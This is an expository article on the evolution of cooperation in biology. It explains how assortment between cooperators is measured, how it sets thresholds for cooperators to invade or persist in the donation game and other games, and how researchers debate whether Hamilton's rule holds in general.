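# Assortment and the threshold for cooperation: how often cooperators must meet each other before they can spread

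## The game, invasion and how assortment is measured

In biology, cooperation means helping another individual at a cost to oneself. Bacteria release enzymes that digest food for every cell nearby, small birds mob a hawk together, and people give blood to strangers. This common behaviour is a puzzle for the theory of natural selection because an individual that accepts help but gives none avoids the cost and should leave more descendants.

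In most explanations that biologists have proposed for cooperation, cooperators can persist if their help goes to other cooperators more often than it would by chance. This excess over chance is called assortment. It can arise because relatives live near each other, or because individuals recognise and choose their partners. How much assortment cooperators need depends on the costs and benefits of helping. Researchers usually work this out with evolutionary game theory, which treats an encounter as a game and the payoffs as offspring. Each player inherits its strategy from a parent or copies it from another individual, rather than deciding what to play, and a strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common.

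### The donation game

In the donation game, two individuals meet once. A cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b greater than c. A defector gives nothing and bears no cost. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and count payoffs in offspring relative to a baseline, so that a payoff of −1 means one fewer offspring than the baseline.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
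| Cooperator's payoff | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Defector's payoff | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

The letters are the standard notation for games between two players with two strategies. Two cooperators earn R each (for "reward"), and two defectors earn P each (for "punishment"). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (for "temptation") and the cooperator earns S (for "sucker"). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, so the donation game is one (3 > 2 > 0 > −1). Unlike in most prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating in the donation game lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does, from 3 to 2 against a cooperator and from 0 to −1 against a defector. In the version many textbooks use, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers the payoff by 2 against a cooperator but by only 1 against a defector.

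Suppose that individuals meet at random and a fraction x of them cooperate. Cooperators and defectors then have the same chance x of meeting a cooperator. A cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. With 20% cooperators, cooperators earn −0.4 and defectors earn 0.6, and with 90% cooperators they earn 1.7 and 2.7. Whatever the value of x, defectors earn 1 more, which is the cost of cooperating.

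The replicator equation, the usual way to turn payoffs into change over time, sets each type's growth rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. For this game it gives dx/dt = −x(1 − x). A population that starts with 99% cooperators is half defectors after about 4.6 units of time and 99% defectors after about 9.2, by which point the average payoff has fallen from 1.98 to 0.02. Defectors earn more than cooperators throughout, but both types earn less as defectors spread.

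The economist Theodore Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, proved that the result also holds for groups of any size that form afresh each generation, provided that an individual's companions don't depend on its own type. With the same companions, say nine others of whom four cooperate, a defector earns more than a cooperator. Both types meet each possible set of companions equally often, so defectors also earn more on average. Cooperation can therefore survive in such a model only if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma or if an individual's companions depend on its type.

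### Invading and persisting

A rare type can invade if its few members earn more than the majority does. A common type can persist if it earns more than a few intruders of the other type. When individuals meet at random, rare cooperators and the defectors around them almost always meet defectors, so cooperators can invade only if S > P. They can persist only if R > T. In the donation game, S < P and R < T, so cooperators can neither invade nor persist when meetings are random.

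In other games, the conditions for invading and for resisting invasion differ. Bergstrom gives a stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, with payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 3. If a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4x and a hare hunter always earns 3, so stag hunters gain ground only when they already make up more than three quarters of the population. They can persist once common but cannot invade. In a snowdrift game, where clearing the road alone still beats leaving it blocked, cooperators can invade but cannot keep defectors out. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, use the payoffs R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0. A rare cooperator earns 1 against the defectors' 0 and so invades, but a rare defector among cooperators earns 4 against their 3 and invades too. With random meetings,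 the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

There are therefore two thresholds. The invasion threshold is the lowest assortment at which a few cooperators increase in a population of defectors, and the persistence threshold is the lowest at which a population of cooperators resists a few defectors.

These statements describe averages in very large populations. In a small population, a losing strategy can take over by luck, so the thresholds are less sharp. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) calculates the effect of luck in a model where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, meetings are random, and each unit of payoff raises reproduction by about 1%. By the paper's formula, in a population of 100, a lone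 cooperator is then 0.37 times as likely to take over a population of defectors as a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. In a population of 1,000, the ratio falls to about 1/22,000.

### The index of assortment

The biologist Alan Grafen proposed a simple model of non-random meeting in 1979. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, an individual meets one of its own type with probability r, and with probability 1 − r it meets a random member of the population, who may of course also be of its own type. Let P(C|C) stand for the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and P(C|D) for the chance that a defector's partner is one. Grafen's model gives

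P(C|C) = r + (1 − r)x and P(C|D) = (1 − r)x.

Subtract the two and x drops out:

r = P(C|C) − P(C|D).

Bergstrom (2003), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, redefined assortment as this difference and called it the "index of assortativity". This is useful because the difference can be calculated for any pattern of meetings, including those that Grafen's process could not produce.

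In a population with 20% cooperators and r = 0.25, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40, and a defector's partner cooperates with probability 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the population has 1,000 individuals in 500 pairs, 80 of the 200 cooperators are paired with each other, forming 40 pairs, and 120 are paired with defectors. The remaining 680 defectors form 340 pairs. Random pairing would produce only 20 pairs of cooperators and 160 mixed pairs.

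Cooperators in this population are assorted even though only 40% of their partners are cooperators, because defectors meet cooperators even less often, 15% of the time. The payoffs are 3 × 0.40 − 1 = 0.20 for a cooperator and 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 for a defector. An r of 0.25 therefore narrows the defector's advantage from 1 to 0.25, but cooperators do better only when r exceeds c/b, which is one third here.

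An index above zero does not guarantee that each type meets its own kind more often than chance. Izquierdo and colleagues give the example of a population split half and half, in which the first type meets its own kind 70% of the time and the second type meets the first 60% of the time. The index is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, but individuals of the second type meet each other only 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. This cannot happen if everybody has exactly one partner, because the number of meetings between the types must then be the same counted from either side. It can happen when individuals choose partners and the payoff of a meeting goes mainly to the one who chose. The index is still the right measure for the donation game, because the payoff gap between the types is b times the index, minus c, however the meetings come about.

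Assortment also depends on whether a meeting takes place at all. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, modelled a habitat with empty sites. An individual meets its own type with a fixed probability and otherwise tries a site at random, which may be empty. An individual that finds nobody neither gains nor loses anything. If the fixed probability is 0.25 and the habitat is full, r is 0.25. If half the sites are empty, half the random tries fail, so like-with-like meetings make up a larger share of the meetings that do happen, and r rises to 0.40. Assortment in this model therefore increases as the population thins out, even though nobody's behaviour changes.

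Measured assortment also depends on when the population is counted. John Maynard Smith's 1964 model, which Bergstrom retells, has mice living in haystacks. Each year two mice, drawn at random from last year's survivors, settle each haystack, and their descendants breed there until the harvest. Some mice are timid and some aggressive, and where one of each settles, the aggressive line wipes out the timid one. Assortment is 0 among the founders but 1 among the mice at harvest, because by then every haystack holds a single type. The harvest figure would be a poor guide to which type spreads, because a founder's number of descendants depends on its own type and its co-founder's, and the founders met at random. Timid mice die out unless a haystack of timid mice produces more than twice as many survivors as an aggressive one, and even then they need a good share of the population to begin with.

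### Relatedness

In 1921, long before game theorists had a measure of this kind, the geneticist Sewall Wright described non-random mating by the correlation between mates. Bergstrom shows that this correlation equals the index when individuals meet in pairs and the index is constant. In the worked case, both partners are cooperators with probability 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, compared with 0.04 if pairing were independent. If a cooperator scores 1 and a defector 0, the covariance between partners' scores is the difference, 0.04. The variance of a single score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the correlation is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

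Covariance divided by variance is also the slope of a regression line. On a graph with each individual's own score, 0 or 1, on the horizontal axis and its partners' average score on the vertical, the average height is P(C|D) at 0 and P(C|C) at 1. The slope of the line through these two averages is the difference between them. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (Joshi, Couzin and colleagues, 2017) uses this slope to measure assortment in simulated animal groups, with the gene for cooperating in place of the behaviour. Biologists now define relatedness as a regression slope of this kind, so relatedness is assortment in a gene, measured on the same scale as r.

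When assortment comes from common descent, r matches the everyday sense of relatedness, in which full siblings have a relatedness of one half, half-siblings a quarter and first cousins an eighth. Suppose each child copies the behaviour of one of its two parents, picked at random, and the parents themselves met at random. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and are certain to match. Otherwise they copy different parents, and one sibling's type carries no information about the other's. With 20% cooperators in the population, a cooperator's sibling cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and a defector's with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so r = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The worked case with r = 0.25 could equally have been a population in which everybody meets a half-sibling.

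The regression definition measures relatedness by comparison with the population at large, which the fractions from family trees don't show. The same two individuals can therefore be closely related compared with one population and unrelated compared with another. Relatedness can also be negative, if partners are less alike than two members of the population picked at random. Researchers can set it directly when they control who is in which group. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), the experimenters cloned the genomes of simulated individuals and filled 200 groups of eight with different mixtures of clones. In a group that is half one clone and half another, each member has three copies of itself among its seven companions, which gives a relatedness of about 0.43 if those clones are rare in other groups.

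### Variation between groups

Many animals, and most people, live in groups rather than pairs, and field data often give the proportion of each group that has some trait. Researchers usually summarize these data with Wright's F_ST, here called F, which is the share of all variation in the trait that lies between groups rather than within them. When F is near 0, any one group is about as varied as the whole population, and when F is near 1, each group is almost uniform and the groups differ from one another (Beheim and Bell, 2024, *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*).

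For a trait that individuals either have or lack, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall proportion with the trait. The variance between groups is the average squared difference between each group's proportion and p, weighted by group size. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, used these formulas to compare clans and ethnic groups in Kenya on 49 social norms.

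F and r measure nearly the same thing, and the difference between them comes from a single individual. Consider groups of n members, all the same size. Regress the proportion of cooperators in a group on the type of one of its members, as in the definition of relatedness, but leave that member in the count. The slope is F, because the covariance between a member's type and its group's proportion equals the variance between groups. Now split the group into the member itself, who is 1/n of it, and the others, who are the remaining (n − 1)/n. The member resembles itself perfectly, with a slope of 1, and resembles the others with a slope of r. So

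F = 1/n + r(n − 1)/n,

and rearranging gives

r = (nF − 1)/(n − 1).

Joshi and colleagues derived a longer formula that allows groups of different sizes and reduces to this one when all groups have n members.

For n = 2 the relation is F = (1 + r)/2, so the 500 pairs with r = 0.25 should have an F of 0.625. Counting directly, 40 pairs are all cooperators, 120 are mixed and 340 are all defectors. The variance between pairs is therefore 0.10, and dividing it by the total variance of 0.16 also gives 0.625. Some authors, including Izquierdo and colleagues, use "Wright's F-statistic" for the correlation between partners. That correlation is r, which is 0.25 here, while the share of variance between pairs is 0.625.

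If groups form at random, r is 0, but F is 1/n because small random samples differ from one another.

### One value of F, two group sizes

Suppose half the groups in a population have 30% cooperators and the other half have 10%. Every group is then 0.1 from the overall proportion of 0.2, so the variance between groups is 0.01. The total variance is 0.16, so F = 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625. This calculation does not use group size. The cooperators look somewhat sorted, since their proportion is three times as high in some groups as in others.

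| | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in a group | 300 or 100 | 3 or 1 |
| F | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| F if groups form at random | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Share of cooperators among a cooperator's companions | 0.249 | 0.167 |
| Share of cooperators among a defector's companions | 0.188 | 0.208 |
| r | 0.062 | −0.042 |

With groups of 1,000, this is real assortment, because random grouping would put nearly every group within 3 or 4 percentage points of 20%, and these groups are 10 points away.

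When half the groups of ten contain three cooperators and half contain one, cooperators meet other cooperators less often than defectors do. In a group with three, each cooperator has two cooperators among its nine companions, while each defector has three. In a group with one, the cooperator has none and each defector has one. Averaged over all the groups, one in six of a cooperator's companions is a cooperator, compared with slightly more than one in five of a defector's. Random grouping would spread the cooperators more unevenly. About 11% of groups would have none and about 12% would have four or more, so each cooperator in those larger clusters would have at least three cooperators as companions. The formula changes sign at a group size of n = 16, which is 1/F.

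The payoffs follow the same pattern. If each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce 3 units, divided equally among the other members of its group, defectors average 1 unit more than cooperators under random grouping. This difference shrinks to 0.82 in the groups of 1,000 and grows to 1.125 in the groups of ten.

All this holds when a cooperator gets nothing back from its own contribution. Pepper (2000), *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution*, calls such traits "other-only", as with an alarm call that warns only the others. It separates them from "whole-group" traits, which affect every member of the group including the actor, as when a dam keeps the builder's own field dry and everyone else's too. For a whole-group trait, the relevant relatedness is F, which counts the actor and cannot be negative because the actor always resembles itself. For an other-only trait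 it is r, which leaves the actor out and can be negative. The same individuals in the same groups can therefore have positive relatedness for one behaviour and negative relatedness for another.

Beheim and Bell point out that the arithmetic of variances gives no basis for calling an F of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 large or small. For an other-only trait, F indicates assortment only when it exceeds 1/n. F exceeds r by (1 − F)/(n − 1), a difference that is negligible in comparisons of peoples of several thousand but matters for birds that feed in fours, where random grouping would produce an F of 0.25 and an r of zero.

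## The threshold when individuals meet once

### Why the threshold is c/b

In the donation game, a cooperator's average payoff is

b × P(C|C) − c.

A defector's is

b × P(C|D).

Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the cooperators' advantage:

b × [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] − c = br − c.

Cooperators increase when r > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third.

The share of cooperators, x, does not appear in the result because random meetings in Grafen's model bring cooperators and defectors the same income, (1 − r)xb, which cancels in the subtraction. The difference is the income rb that cooperators get from non-random meetings with their own type, minus the cost. With r = 0.5, cooperators earn 0.515 and defectors 0.015 when 1% of the population cooperates, and 1.985 and 1.485 when 99% does. The difference is 0.5 in both cases.

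The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(br − c), so cooperators increase when r is above the threshold c/b and decrease when it is below, and they do so faster the further r is from the threshold. At r = 0.5, cooperators grow from 1% to half of the population in about 9 units of time. At r = 0.35, just above the threshold, they take about 92.

The cancellation requires r to be the same at every frequency. If r varies, cooperators increase only at frequencies where r exceeds c/b, so whether they can invade depends on r when they are rare. The derivation also assumes that a cooperator always gives b and loses c, whatever its partner does. Most of the disagreement described below comes from dropping this second assumption.

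### Relatives

The inequality rb > c is called Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964. The derivation above counts the help that each type receives, whereas Hamilton counted the effects of an individual's behaviour on itself and its relatives. He multiplied each effect by the individual's relatedness to the one affected, and added the results to a baseline of 1 to get the individual's inclusive fitness. In the donation game, cooperating changes inclusive fitness by −c + rb, which is positive when rb > c. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016) reconstruct Hamilton's derivation in *Inclusive Fitness*.

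*Foundations of Social Evolution* (Frank, 1998) describes relatedness as an exchange rate. Sisters have a relatedness of one half, so a gene leaves the same number of copies whether its carrier raises one offspring of her own or uses the same resources to help her sister raise two more. A gene for helping therefore spreads if b is more than 2c when the help goes to full siblings, more than 4c when it goes to half-siblings, and more than 8c when it goes to first cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gene spreads if the help goes to full siblings but not if it goes to half-siblings or cousins.

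Bergstrom calculated the index of assortativity for relatives under both genetic and cultural inheritance and connected it to Hamilton's theory. The two kinds of inheritance can give different values for the same pair of relatives. The value of one half for siblings assumes that every child copies one of its parents. If a child does so only with probability v and otherwise copies a random adult, both siblings copy a parent with probability v², and their assortment r falls to v²/2. With v = 0.8, r is 0.32, just below the threshold of one third. If the parents also resemble each other, with a correlation of m, siblings who copy different parents still match more often than chance, and r rises to v²(1 + m)/2. With v = 0.8 and m = 0.2, r is 0.38, which is above the threshold.

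### Learning from the partner

People also learn from others of their own age, and this can make cooperation spread even if partners meet at random. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021) models a population in which individuals play the donation game with a random partner and then try to copy someone's behaviour. That person is their partner with probability α and otherwise a random member of the population. The copying succeeds with probability T. Afterwards, individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs.

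If cooperation and defection are equally easy to copy, cooperators spread when

c < b × αT/(1 − T).

This follows from tracing where each adult's behaviour came from. An adult still behaves as it did in the game with probability 1 − T, and now behaves as its partner did with probability αT. A cooperator at the time of reproduction is therefore more likely than a defector to have borne the cost c, by a margin of 1 − T, and to have received the benefit b, by a margin of αT. Cooperators do better than defectors if αT × b exceeds (1 − T) × c. Copying helps cooperators because some individuals who received help have since become cooperators, and some who bore the cost of helping have since become defectors.

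With a benefit three times the cost, T has to exceed 0.25 for cooperation to evolve if people always learn from their partner, and 0.4 if they do so half the time. Cohen and colleagues also simulated a grid of 100 by 100 sites where individuals play with one random neighbour and learn from another random neighbour. Each individual has eight neighbours, so the partner and the person they learn from are the same one time in eight. The highest cost at which cooperation evolved agreed with the formula. For the same ratio of benefit to cost, the formula requires T to exceed 0.73 in this case.

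Cohen and colleagues call αT/(1 − T) a measure of "cultural relatedness" or cultural assortment. It isn't on quite the same scale as r, which is a difference between two probabilities and so can't exceed 1. Their measure is a ratio of two margins and can be larger than 1. For example, it is 1.5 when α = 1 and T = 0.6.

If one behaviour is easier to copy than the other, the condition no longer has the form of Hamilton's rule. Let cooperation be copied successfully with probability T_A and defection with probability T_B, and let v again be the chance that a child copies its parent. Rare cooperators then increase if

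c × v(1 − T_B) < b × vαT_A + (T_A − T_B).

The last term contains neither the benefit nor the cost. If playing and learning are not linked (α = 0), the benefit drops out, and cooperation spreads only if it is easy enough to copy and its cost is low enough. With T_A = 0.5, T_B = 0.4 and v = 1, for instance, it spreads if the cost is below one sixth of the baseline number of offspring.

The link between playing and learning may not last. Cooperation and defection can coexist when defection is easier to copy, and Cohen and colleagues asked what then happens to a gene that alters α. When children always copied their parents, only genes that lower α could spread. Each such gene reduces the share of cooperators, and the authors expect this to continue until cooperation disappears.

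### Two thresholds for other payoffs

In the donation game, the invasion threshold and the persistence threshold are both c/b. For general payoffs R, S, T and P they differ. Very rare cooperators meet each other with probability r and otherwise meet defectors, so they earn rR + (1 − r)S, while the defectors around them earn P. Cooperators invade if rR + (1 − r)S > P, which rearranges to

r > (P − S)/(R − S).

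In a population of cooperators, nearly everybody earns R. Rare defectors meet each other with probability r and otherwise meet cooperators, so they earn rP + (1 − r)T. Cooperators persist if this is less than R, or

r > (T − R)/(T − P).

Both formulas assume that the denominators are positive, as they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

With the textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the invasion threshold is 1/3 and the persistence threshold is 1/2. Between them, cooperators can invade but cannot take over, so the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators, and at r = 0.45 at about 64%. Lowering T to 3.5 leaves the invasion threshold at 1/3 but reduces the persistence threshold to 1/5. Between 1/5 and 1/3, each type can keep the other out, and the outcome depends on where the population starts. At r = 0.25, cooperators take over if they already make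 up more than two thirds of the population and die out if they make up less.

Cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff by P − S against a defector and by T − R against a cooperator. If g = R − P is the gain when two players both cooperate instead of both defecting, the invasion threshold is (P − S)/(g + P − S) and the persistence threshold is (T − R)/(g + T − R), so the larger loss gives the higher threshold. In the textbook game, the loss is 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, so cooperators need more assortment to persist than to invade. In the donation game, both losses are c and g is b − c, so both thresholds equal c/b.

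| Game | R, S, T, P | Invasion threshold | Persistence threshold | Between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2, −1, 3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | No gap |
| Textbook prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Both types coexist |
| The same with T = 3.5 | 3, 0, 3.5, 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | Depends on the start |
| Snowdrift game | 3, 1, 4, 0 | None: they invade at r = 0 | 1/4 | Both types coexist |
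| Stag hunt | 4, 0, 3, 3 | 3/4 | None: they persist at r = 0 | Depends on the start |

In the stag hunt, assortment below the invasion threshold still lowers the share of the population that stag hunters need to spread. At r = 0.5, they spread once they make up more than half of the population, compared with more than three quarters without assortment.

The population geneticists Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza described this pattern in 1982. In a model of meetings like Grafen's, they asked when each strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using it resists small numbers of any other. As Cooney and colleagues summarise the result, cooperation is the only stable strategy above the higher of two levels of assortment. Below the lower level, defection is stable, and in a prisoner's dilemma it is the only stable strategy. The two levels are the invasion and persistence thresholds.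 Between them, neither strategy is stable with the textbook payoffs, and both are stable with T = 3.5.

### Small populations

In a finite population with no mutation, chance eventually removes one of the two types, so coexistence is only temporary. Cooney and colleagues therefore compare a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population with a lone defector's. From their formula, the cooperator has the better chance if

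r > (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

For the textbook payoffs this is 3/7 (about 0.43), between the invasion threshold of 1/3 and the persistence threshold of 1/2. With T = 3.5 it is 3/11 (about 0.27), and in the donation game it is again c/b.

A type that starts with one individual has to pass through every possible composition of the population before it takes over, and the formula adds up the cooperators' advantage over all of them. This advantage changes linearly as cooperators become more common, so its average equals its value when half the population cooperates. The finite-population threshold is therefore the assortment at which both types get the same payoff in an evenly split population.

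In the model of Cooney and colleagues, this threshold does not depend on population size or the strength of selection, but how much it matters does. In a population of 100 with the textbook payoffs, where each unit of payoff raises reproduction by about 1%, a lone cooperator at r = 0.4 is 0.91 times as likely to take over as a lone defector, even though cooperators would invade a very large population at the same r. At r = 0.5 it is 1.28 times as likely, and if each type mutates into the other at the same very low rate, the population consists entirely of cooperators about 56% of the time.

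Cooney and colleagues also found that more assortment raises cooperators' relative rate of increase at every composition of the population in some games. This happens if each player does at least as well with a cooperating partner as with a defecting one, whatever the player itself does (R ≥ S and T ≥ P, with at least one inequality strict). Prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts all meet this condition. More assortment improves cooperators' chance of taking over in a wider set of games, those in which R − S exceeds P − T.

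A game with R = 4, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 2 belongs only to the wider set. In this game, defectors do better against each other than against cooperators. When cooperators make up more than 80% of the population, extra assortment helps defectors more, because it brings the few defectors together. Below 80% it helps cooperators more, as it does on average over the whole range.

### What b and c mean when costs depend on the partner

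The textbook prisoner's dilemma has no single benefit b or cost c to put into Hamilton's rule. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 4 if the partner defects, but costs 2 and gives 3 if the partner cooperates. The first pair would put the threshold at 1/4 and the second at 2/3, but the actual threshold is 1/3 when cooperators are rare and 1/2 when they are common.

These costs and benefits come from the counterfactual method, which compares a player's payoff with what it would have been had one player acted differently. With b and c defined this way, van Veelen and colleagues found that Hamilton's rule matches the direction of selection in general only if the game, like the donation game, has "equal gains from switching", meaning that cooperating costs the same whatever the partner does.

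Van Veelen and colleagues showed that the rule also holds when behaviour changes in small steps, as long as payoffs are locally linear and the population stays close to uniform. For example, individuals might cooperate with some probability that mutations alter slightly. In a population that never cooperates, a slightly more cooperative mutant almost always helps a defecting partner, at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, so it spreads if r exceeds 1/4. In a population that always cooperates, a slightly less cooperative mutant saves a cost of 2 and withholds a benefit of 3, so it fails if r exceeds 2/3. These two thresholds are correct for gradual strategies, although they were wrong for all-or-nothing ones. The threshold in this game therefore depends on the size of the mutations as well as on the payoffs.

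Defenders of a fully general Hamilton's rule define b and c by regression. They fit the equation

payoff = constant − c × (own type) + b × (partner's type)

to the whole population by least squares, with types scored 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors. With these values of b and c, rb > c holds exactly when cooperators are increasing, whatever the game. The evolutionary biologist David Queller took this route in 1992, and Gardner, West and Wild (2011) and Rousset (2015) are among those who have defended it since. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) also presents it as a way to keep the rule correct when payoffs are not additive.

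For the textbook payoffs and r = 0.4, the regression gives these values:

| Share of cooperators | b | c | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.71 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| One third | 3.57 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Near 1 | 3.29 | 1.71 | −0.40 |

The rule correctly predicts that cooperators invade, stop increasing at one third of the population, and decline when they are common. But its costs and benefits change with the frequency of cooperators, even though the game stays the same. They also change with r, so c/b isn't a threshold that can be calculated beforehand and compared with r.

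In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists answered that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Both statements can be defended because they rest on different definitions of b and c. Van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the rule can be violated under the counterfactual definition but not under the regression definition.

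Critics of the regression definition object that its b and c don't describe the behaviour's effects. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, calculated the cost that a hypothetical experiment would find in a simple model with non-additive payoffs, and it differed from the regression cost. The two costs also differ in the textbook game. At r = 0.4 with one third cooperators, the regression cost is 1.43. Turning a random defector into a cooperator would lower its payoff by 1.2 on average, and turning a random cooperator into a defector would raise its payoff by 1.6. Averaged over the whole population, these changes give a cost of 1.33.

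Another objection is that the regression rule makes no predictions. Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that one must already know how the trait's frequency changed to run the regression. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) adds that the rule covers every case of natural selection, including those where r is zero, so what it explains is debatable.

### Van Veelen's general rule and the replies

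In the most recent attempt to settle the matter, van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, keeps the regression but lets its equation have as many terms as the biology requires. Each extra term has its own benefit and its own measure of relatedness, and the trait spreads if the products of benefit and relatedness add up to more than c. For two players who either cooperate or defect, a single extra term is enough, for the case where both cooperate. This gives a rule that Queller had already proposed in 1985, before the version with shifting costs:

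r × b₁ + [r + (1 − r)x] × b₂ > c.

Here b₁ is what a cooperator gives to a defecting partner, c is the payoff a player loses by cooperating with a defecting partner, and b₂ is the extra payoff, positive or negative, that each player gets when both cooperate. The expression in square brackets is P(C|C). For the textbook payoffs, b₁ = 4, b₂ = −1 and c = 1. The rule then gives both thresholds, r > 1/3 at x = 0 and r > 1/2 at x = 1, while b₁, b₂ and c stay the same at every frequency. If b₂ is zero, the rule reduces to Hamilton's rule.

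Van Veelen's main argument is that predicting the direction of selection correctly is no reason to prefer Hamilton's rule, because even a rule that ignores social effects does so. One such rule comes from regressing payoff on an individual's own type alone. In the donation game with r = 0.5, it correctly predicts that cooperators spread, because they earn 0.5 more, but it makes cooperation look directly beneficial to the cooperator. Biologists reject this description because it hides the help that cooperators receive from each other. Van Veelen concludes that they should, for the same reason, reject a two-term rule for a game that needs three terms. A rule is poorly chosen if its supposed constants change with the make-up of the population.

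The paper's simulated data show the same problem. Van Veelen generated offspring numbers for 27,500 parents so that expected offspring rose with the square of a genetic score, with no linear effect. A straight-line regression nevertheless gave a linear effect of 0.98, and the equation for the change in the score still balanced exactly.

*eLife* published the paper with its reviews, two largely favourable and one hostile, and van Veelen's replies. The hostile reviewer objected that Hamilton's rule is already general and exact, so it needs no extra terms. Van Veelen agreed that the standard rule always gives the right direction and replied that the paper had said so repeatedly. The paper adds generality by widening the range of equations that researchers can fit. The same reviewer noted that Smith, Van Dyken and Zee had already added polynomial terms to Hamilton's rule in a 2010 study of cooperating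 bacteria. Van Veelen replied that most of the curvature they found came from how they measured fitness, and that it nearly vanished when growth rates were used instead.

A deeper criticism concerned the purpose of the regression. Its defenders say they are only describing a population, not estimating anything from data, so they need not worry about fitting the wrong equation. Rousset defends it on the grounds that the regression's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the variables in it. Van Veelen answered that least squares guarantees this for any equation, including the one that leaves out social effects. In the textbook game, the errors of the two-term equation are correlated with the missing term. And in a theoretical model, the researcher has written down the payoffs and has no need to replace them with a simpler equation.

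This seems right for thresholds. Someone who knows the payoffs can calculate both thresholds in advance from the longer rule, whereas the two-term regression must be rerun for every combination of r and x. The advantage is smaller in the field, where nobody knows the payoffs beforehand. Allen notes that van Veelen's method, like the older regression, doesn't predict the outcome of selection from data, and that its benefit is that it describes the interaction more accurately. One of the favourable reviewers doubted that field biologists could estimate the additional terms, since they rarely estimate even b, c and r and usually test instead whether closer relatives help each other more.

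## The threshold when benefits are shared in a group

Hunters who share meat with the whole camp, and warriors who defend it, help everyone in their group, including themselves. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) gives hunting and war as examples of such whole-group traits. Theorists usually model them with the linear public goods game, in which each cooperator in a group of n gives up c to produce a benefit b. All n members, including defectors, share this benefit equally, so each receives b/n. The game is linear because each extra cooperator adds the same b/n to everyone's payoff, however many there already are.

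### The threshold in a group of n

In a group with k cooperators, a defector earns kb/n and a cooperator earns kb/n − c. A cooperator's group contains the cooperator itself and, on average, (n − 1) × P(C|C) others. A defector's group contains (n − 1) × P(C|D) cooperators on average. A cooperator's average payoff is therefore

b[1 + (n − 1)P(C|C)]/n − c,

and a defector's is

b(n − 1)P(C|D)/n.

Subtracting the second from the first shows that cooperators increase when

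b(1 + (n − 1)r)/n > c,

which rearranges to

r > (nc/b − 1)/(n − 1).

Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) use the same expression for rare cooperators in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, with example benefits of 2, 4 and 8 times the cost. In a group of ten, the corresponding thresholds are 0.44, 0.17 and 0.03.

| Group size | b/c = 2 | b/c = 3 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 8 |
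|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | Below 0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The threshold rises with group size because a cooperator's own share of the benefit shrinks. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator in a group of ten gets 0.3 back, so its net cost is 0.7, and the other nine receive 2.7 between them. Hamilton's rule with these net figures is 2.7r > 0.7, which gives the threshold of 0.26 in the table. In a group of 100, the cooperator gets back 0.03, and the threshold is almost c/b.

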